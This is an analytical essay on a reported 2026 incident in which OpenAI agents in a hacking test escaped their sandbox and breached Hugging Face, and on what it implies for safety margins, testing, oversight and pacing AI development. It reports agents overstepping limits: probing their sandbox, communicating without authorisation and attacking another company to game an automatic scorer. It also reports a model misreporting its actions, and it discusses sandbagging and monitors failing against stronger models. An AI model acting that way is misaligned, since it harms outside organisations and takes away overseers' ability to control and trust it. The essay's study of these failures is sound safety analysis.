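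Some experts deny that the agents did anything unasked. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to OpenAI's account. He pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and said that the system "followed specific instructions". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent had only done what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, answered in the same article that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

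Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and some refused to take part, so the task evidently did not require it. Cools is right that people are responsible for the safeguards they remove, but they may also have misjudged what would happen next. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave, so outsiders can't check how clearly it ruled out attacks on other companies.

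This tendency was already known. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on benchmarks for years and had recently become expert hackers, so hacking in order to cheat was a natural result. Epoch AI recalls a smaller, earlier incident in which the AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems instead.

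OpenAI's training records contained warnings too. During a training run that helped produce the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, describes this as "not that hidden". OpenAI says it found the pattern only when it searched old records after the incident, using monitoring tools it had improved with the benefit of hindsight. Both accounts can be true if nobody had been looking for the evidence. Staff would presumably have looked if they had expected such behaviour, so the lack of a search suggests that they did not. But they may also have had too much data to review. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training said that tests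 produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

Even people who read the records closely found it hard to tell what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get secret information for cheating on the test, and most commentators took this to mean the answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as legitimately found. But the agents had misjudged the scorer too. It did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

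Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" near the end of their work, when they received fuller data. An engineer on call on 27 June had little chance of working out those aims in a few hours. But to stop the agents, she didn't need to know why they were misusing an internal service.

### Whether staff knew enough and did not act

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, that its models were using a software weakness to reach the internet. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post published the same day says that they should have.

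Different people at OpenAI knew different things about the message board, so it is misleading to say that "OpenAI knew". One team saw the board in May. Responders found it again on 27 June and connected it with the hacking test. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. No single person may have had all the information, in which case nobody considered it all and misjudged it.

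That defence doesn't cover the decision on 27 June, when the staff on call had traced the alert to its source and still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. Because the run was a hacking test, they may have taken signs of hacking to mean it was going well. Or they may not have wanted to interrupt an expensive run, or not have been sure they had the authority to. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests the old ones were unclear.

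Familiarity may also have played a part. An anonymous OpenAI employee told *TIME*, according to The Decoder, that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". If the earlier escapes did no harm outside the company, each would have made the next seem less alarming. Moore and Healy describe a similar error, in which people's estimates stay too close to their past experience, and developers could make it without being proud.

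On 27 June, the staff would surely have decided differently if they had rated the agents correctly, since nobody would knowingly allow a break-in at another company. In that sense, underestimation was a cause. But a rule that any unexplained breach of a sandbox stops the run would also have prevented the harm, even if the person applying it had no opinion about what the agents could do. The lack of such a rule might reflect an earlier judgement that the agents weren't dangerous enough to need one, or simply a reluctance to stop runs for false alarms.

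OpenAI has focused on detecting trouble sooner. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. In October it replayed the incident with its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI had studied the incident while improving its monitors. A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

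Faster alerts would have solved only part of the problem in June. Staff got an alert on 27 June, investigated it and identified the right test. They then had two weeks to prevent the break-in.

### Ordinary security failings and the value of publicity

Some security experts think ordinary security mistakes are enough to explain the escape, without developers having misjudged their AI. SANS calls it "a classic containment failure" and finds the techniques mundane, though not the agents' ability to combine them without supervision. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared the same login credentials, for example, which is poor practice whatever is inside them. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur formerly at Meta, thought OpenAI should have found a way to cut the test off from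 other networks completely, though he said he didn't know the details of the setup.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but misjudgement is still part of the explanation, because people secure a sandbox according to what they think is in it. An engineer who expects a clumsy program to stay put may reasonably accept a shared password. But organisations also leave gaps open to attackers whose abilities are well known. Hugging Face had not built the agents or set them loose, and Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the company said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been anticipating. The agents still got in, through flaws the company didn't know about, so judging AI systems' abilities correctly would not have been enough to keep them out.

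A more cynical view is that OpenAI benefited from the story. SANS warned that such disclosures "double as capability marketing" and advised readers to treat this one as marketing until an independent party corroborated it. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, relayed an engineer's remark that the first report read like marketing, and stressed that OpenAI had removed safeguards that might have prevented the attack. He still thought the incident should be a wake-up call.

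The break-in was certainly real, because Hugging Face announced it before either company knew who was responsible. METR and Redwood have since supplied some of the independent corroboration that SANS asked for, but their inquiry had serious limits. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) point out that three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and gave them no access to the research model behind 95% of the agents. They had so much to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis.

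The story also had drawbacks as publicity for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. A company seeking publicity would probably not have added that its staff had missed warnings for weeks.

The suspicion is still useful for weighing OpenAI's statements. Its talk of a changed threat deserves some scepticism, because saying that its models were more powerful than it realised flatters the company and makes the failure sound harder to avoid. Its admissions about May and June, that staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue, deserve more trust because they do neither. Inaction is therefore a better supported explanation for the failure than underrated ability, though this leaves open why staff thought they could wait.

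### Intrusions during tests at Anthropic and Meta

Axios reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's cases seem to have a simpler cause. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches took place in misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, about three months after the earliest.

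OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found weaknesses that its designers didn't know about. Designers can misconfigure a test, perhaps by leaving open a connection they thought they had closed, even if they know exactly how capable the model is. If Anthropic's description is right, its breaches are therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's that developers misjudged what their models could do.

They may still be evidence of some misjudgement. An open connection does little harm if the model is too weak to exploit it, so a developer who recognises how capable a model is has more reason to check the connections before a test and watch the model during it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Anthropic reported its breaches after OpenAI had disclosed its own. This is consistent with Anthropic not having thought the risk worth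 investigating until another company's models showed that it was. A company also has a reason to describe its own systems as "misconfigured", because the word suggests a mistake that is easy to fix.

Either kind of mistake could explain what Meta admitted, since a model can reach a real system through a connection someone left open or by breaking through a barrier.

These cases, like any list of incidents, can't show whether developers usually underestimate their systems, because a laboratory that overestimates a model uses more safeguards than necessary and has no incident to report.

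## 2023 to 2026: allowing for misjudgement when deciding about AI

A laboratory that overestimates a model pays for safeguards it didn't need, while one that underestimates a model may let it break into another company. If underestimating is the worse mistake, the laboratory should prepare for a stronger model than it expects. Shopkeepers have a similar problem when they order newspapers, because a missed sale and an unsold copy cost them different amounts. The formula for the best number of copies to order also gives the size of a safety margin.

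### How large a margin should be

Suppose a developer can measure a model's capability and the protection around it on the same scale. She isn't sure of the capability, so she assigns probabilities to a range of values. Her loss is u for each unit by which capability exceeds protection, and o for each unit by which protection exceeds capability.

Let F(q) be the probability that capability is no higher than q. If she has protected up to q and adds one more small unit, the unit saves u if capability is above q and wastes o if it isn't. She should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

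u × (1 − F(q)) = o × F(q)

Solving for F(q) gives

F(q) = u / (u + o)

The best level of protection is therefore the u/(u + o) quantile of her estimate. If the two mistakes are equally bad, this is the median, and she needs no margin. If u is 99 and o is 1, it is the 99th percentile. For a normal (bell-shaped) estimate with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, that is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so she should protect up to about 123.

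Now suppose she has the centre right but is too sure of it, and the true standard deviation is 20. A level of 123 is then 1.16 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance that capability exceeds it is about 12% instead of 1%. To keep the chance at 1%, she would have needed a level of about 147. If she had used the correct spread, she would have stopped at 123 only if she had underrated the model by about 23 points.

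Overprecision does this even without any tendency to underrate machines, and it is the form of overconfidence that psychologists have found most consistently. It matters here because protecting too little and protecting too much are not equally bad. If they were, she would protect up to 100 whichever standard deviation she believed.

The formula works less well for irreversible losses. It assumes that harm grows in proportion to the shortfall in protection, but a system that escapes permanently may do the same damage whether it exceeded the protection by one unit or fifty. The best level of protection then depends on the extreme end of the estimate, the part people know least about.

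The formula also minimises the average loss, which suits a shopkeeper who orders newspapers every day. A developer who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe on each of 70 releases has about an even chance of at least one catastrophe, and there may be no later releases to make up for it. If she treats that loss as infinite, the formula's answer is unlimited protection, which in practice means not building the system. Nobody has measured u and o for advanced AI, so the 99 and the 1 are only illustrations.

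### Estimating capability without going too low

The formula needs an estimate of capability, and tests tend to give a low one. A model that fails to solve a problem may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability, provided the model hadn't memorised the answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, adds that testers can't draw out everything that internet users will after a model's release, so developers should set their thresholds with that in mind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies call for tests that elicit a model's full capabilities, usually before release, during training and after release.

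OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a programming model, describes some of the methods. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or partly withheld 30% of its answers on a test of practical knowledge about biological weapons, which made it look less able than it was. On hacking puzzles, OpenAI gives a model 12 attempts and counts one success as a pass. If a model had a one in ten chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would pass about 72% of the time.

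OpenAI also acts before it has proof. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability to cause severe harm. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to such harm and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. No test directly measures whether a model could run a large hacking campaign, so OpenAI uses what it calls canary thresholds. Each severely harmful past attack it studied had required three skills: finding serious weaknesses, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI then chose a test for each skill.

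A model can pass all three tests and still be unable to attack a well-defended company. OpenAI admits, for example, that its simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders. But a model that passes all three might have the ability, so OpenAI treats it as if it does. The company's ratings for hacking show how the rule has worked:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but a model would probably reach High soon |
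| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

OpenAI's November prediction came true in under three months, which counts against the idea that developers always underestimate what is coming. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Conclusive evidence came over the next few weeks, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer. If OpenAI had waited for that result, Astra would have spent 25 more days under the weaker rules.

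The August warning proved correct, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is cautious enough. If ignoring a real danger is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, a developer deciding whether to take precautions should do so whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Most of her precautions should then turn out to be unnecessary, and if nearly all of them were needed, she is probably acting too late.

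Thresholds also have to be set well below the danger point, because a model just short of a threshold is nearly as capable as a model just past it. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. It scored 87% on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference was about three attempts.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a numerical safety margin. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective training compute (its computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It also aimed to design the tests to give a warning when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If the tests gave no warning, the model's effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a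 factor of 1.5 below that level.

Critics asked whether the increases in compute between tests were small enough. OpenAI's first framework, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* said this might be wiser than testing at wider intervals, because one ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and another might emerge over a threefold increase or less.

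In October 2024 Anthropic largely replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with judgement, and asked its testers to forecast informally whether more training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests. Compute had become a poorer guide because developers were making models much more capable after the main stage of training. The new approach is more flexible, but it is also more exposed to forecasters' overprecision, which the buffer partly guarded against. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, and outsiders have started to review parts of them.

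### Whether any test could clear a system

If tests give only a lower bound on a system's abilities, a system that fails every test might still be dangerous. Critics can therefore object that the argument from underestimation would forbid releasing any system, even a chess program.

This is wrong about most systems, because failing a good test is evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Her test would detect the skill 95% of the time, and a model without the skill always fails. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill falls to

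(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2%

That is still slightly above the 1% at which she should take precautions, but failing a second, equally good test with independent errors would bring it below 0.1%. If poor elicitation meant that the first test detected the skill only half the time, the chance would still be 11% after the model failed it. Better elicitation therefore lets developers clear models as well as catch dangerous ones. OpenAI's canary thresholds work similarly. If an attack requires three skills and a model clearly lacks one, the model can't carry out the attack alone, and OpenAI rated several models below High for this reason.

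The objection is stronger when it concerns what a system will do unasked. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 such tests without misbehaving, and a widely used model does far more than 100 tasks.

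A new setting may also bring out different behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from single models to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation, and called it "a mess".

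A system might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. It could do so on both tests, so the errors would not be independent and the calculation above would fail. The objection is right that test scores can't clear systems capable of this. But this doesn't make the argument absurd, since nobody certifies an airliner on test flights alone either. Engineers also have to show from the design why it should hold together in conditions the pilots never met.

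### Safety cases and weaker overseers

Engineers call the document that makes this kind of argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers can make the case by arguing that a model couldn't do serious harm, that it could but wouldn't try, or that their safeguards would stop it if it tried.

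In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training new models. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal might not be enough, but that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

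Someone still has to give that order. Monitors can help by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is useful only if the reasoning shows what the model will try to do. If the model is more capable than the person or system monitoring it, the safety case depends on how well a weaker monitor can check a stronger model. Researchers have begun to measure this with AI systems in both roles.

One method is debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges weren't shown. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. This is encouraging, but the judges were weaker than the debaters mainly because they lacked information, rather than skill.

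In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how gaps in ability affect oversight. They gave AI systems Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for overseeing others and for evading oversight in four games. They then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted system checks a stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. When the final system was 400 points above the first in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% at catching deliberate flaws in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

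Similarly, *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a 2024 study of weak language models judging strong ones found that oversight was possible in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability became too large. The exact percentages come from simplified games between the models of the time, so they shouldn't be applied to people overseeing a future system. The general finding is that oversight gets worse as the gap grows, at a rate that depends heavily on the task. Overseers may therefore gain more from changing how they check a system, for example by having a second system look for mistakes, than from trying harder to follow its reasoning.

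People who delegate checking to AI take on its errors too. Greenblatt wrote that the output of the AI assistants used in the Hugging Face inquiry was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

### Slowing down

If protection lags behind capability, a developer can strengthen the protection or slow the growth of capability. OpenAI did some of both in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back a large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 20 September a model in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI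 stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests were useful for assessing propensity here, because the newer model did worse on them than the older one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, OpenAI might have cancelled the release even without a safety policy.

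Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that more capable agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do far more damage. He thought that within six to 12 months such agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

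Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

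His argument doesn't require anyone to underestimate AI, since a developer with a perfect estimate of next year's model would still need time to build protection against it. But slowing down should also make estimates more accurate, because testers have less to extrapolate if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

Outsiders would find it hard to verify such a slowdown. Amodei compared a speed limit on AI's self-improvement to Cold War arms control agreements. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the companies before agreeing on limits, as Amodei proposes.

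### What became of the promises

Altman agreed with Amodei on 12 September and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Within weeks both companies were arguing with evaluators over who would control what the evaluators published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

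By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on quite different terms:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and data, and only employees whom OpenAI chooses | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
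| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei proposed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need approval to publish.

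OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Its agreement with METR covers one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. A fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things.

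OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says they support its commitments under a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. That week California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

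An outside evaluator helps against underestimation mainly because she has less reason to want a low estimate. She loses some of that advantage if the company chooses her, decides whom she may question and can end the arrangement. Even then, the right to publish unwelcome findings makes her a better check, and METR now has that right at Anthropic.

There has been less progress on the other two steps. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Mowshowitz replied in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution will be enough, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy makes no sense. Mowshowitz considers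 even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology and tend to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think the important question is how much power people give a system, rather than how intelligent it is.

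They therefore favour resilience over restriction. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. To protect people from fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on filters and secure accounts than on trying to build a language model that could never write such an email. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies is hard to enforce, concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those companies' safeguards. If the safeguards fail, a society that relied on them will be less prepared.

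Resilience is an attractive response to misjudgement because it doesn't require a precise estimate of what the next model can do. Patching software and keeping backups help against weak and strong attackers, human or machine. A company that gave every program only the access it needed would also have been better protected against OpenAI's agents.

But resilience works best against harm that people can recover from. It also takes time to build, and pacing could provide that time, so the two approaches conflict less than their supporters suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, which is less reassuring about hacking than about medicine, because an attacker can use a system without anyone's approval, while a hospital can take ten years to adopt one. If change comes faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society may not have enough time to adapt.

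### The price of too much caution

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is the usual example of excessive caution. In February 2019 the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. By then, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

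The delay was not necessarily a mistake just because the harm was not what OpenAI had feared, since most sensible precautions turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The delay did little direct damage, as researchers waited nine months for a model that would soon be obsolete. It also gave little protection, because in August two graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing time. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restrictions are hard to maintain.

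The delay did its greater harm to credibility. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (June 2026), the software developer Manton Reece mentioned GPT-2 when he doubted Anthropic's call for the option to pause AI development temporarily. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI in 2019, and Reece wrote that their fear of a model that now seems quaint made it harder to take them seriously, though he allowed that they might be right this time. He also found it convenient that Anthropic would keep earning billions during a pause. False alarms can therefore make people less willing to act on a later warning, and the simple formula leaves out this harm.

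The direct drawbacks of caution are larger now. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer networks. It also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. While other defenders wait for access, an attacker may find a flaw they could have fixed, so excessive caution can cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

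Someone who takes these costs seriously might put u at only nine times o. The formula then gives the 90th percentile, which is about 113 if the standard deviation is 10. But if the true standard deviation is 20, she should protect up to about 126. That is slightly more than the 123 the formula gives someone who thinks underprotection is 99 times worse than overprotection but is too sure of her estimate and uses a standard deviation of 10.
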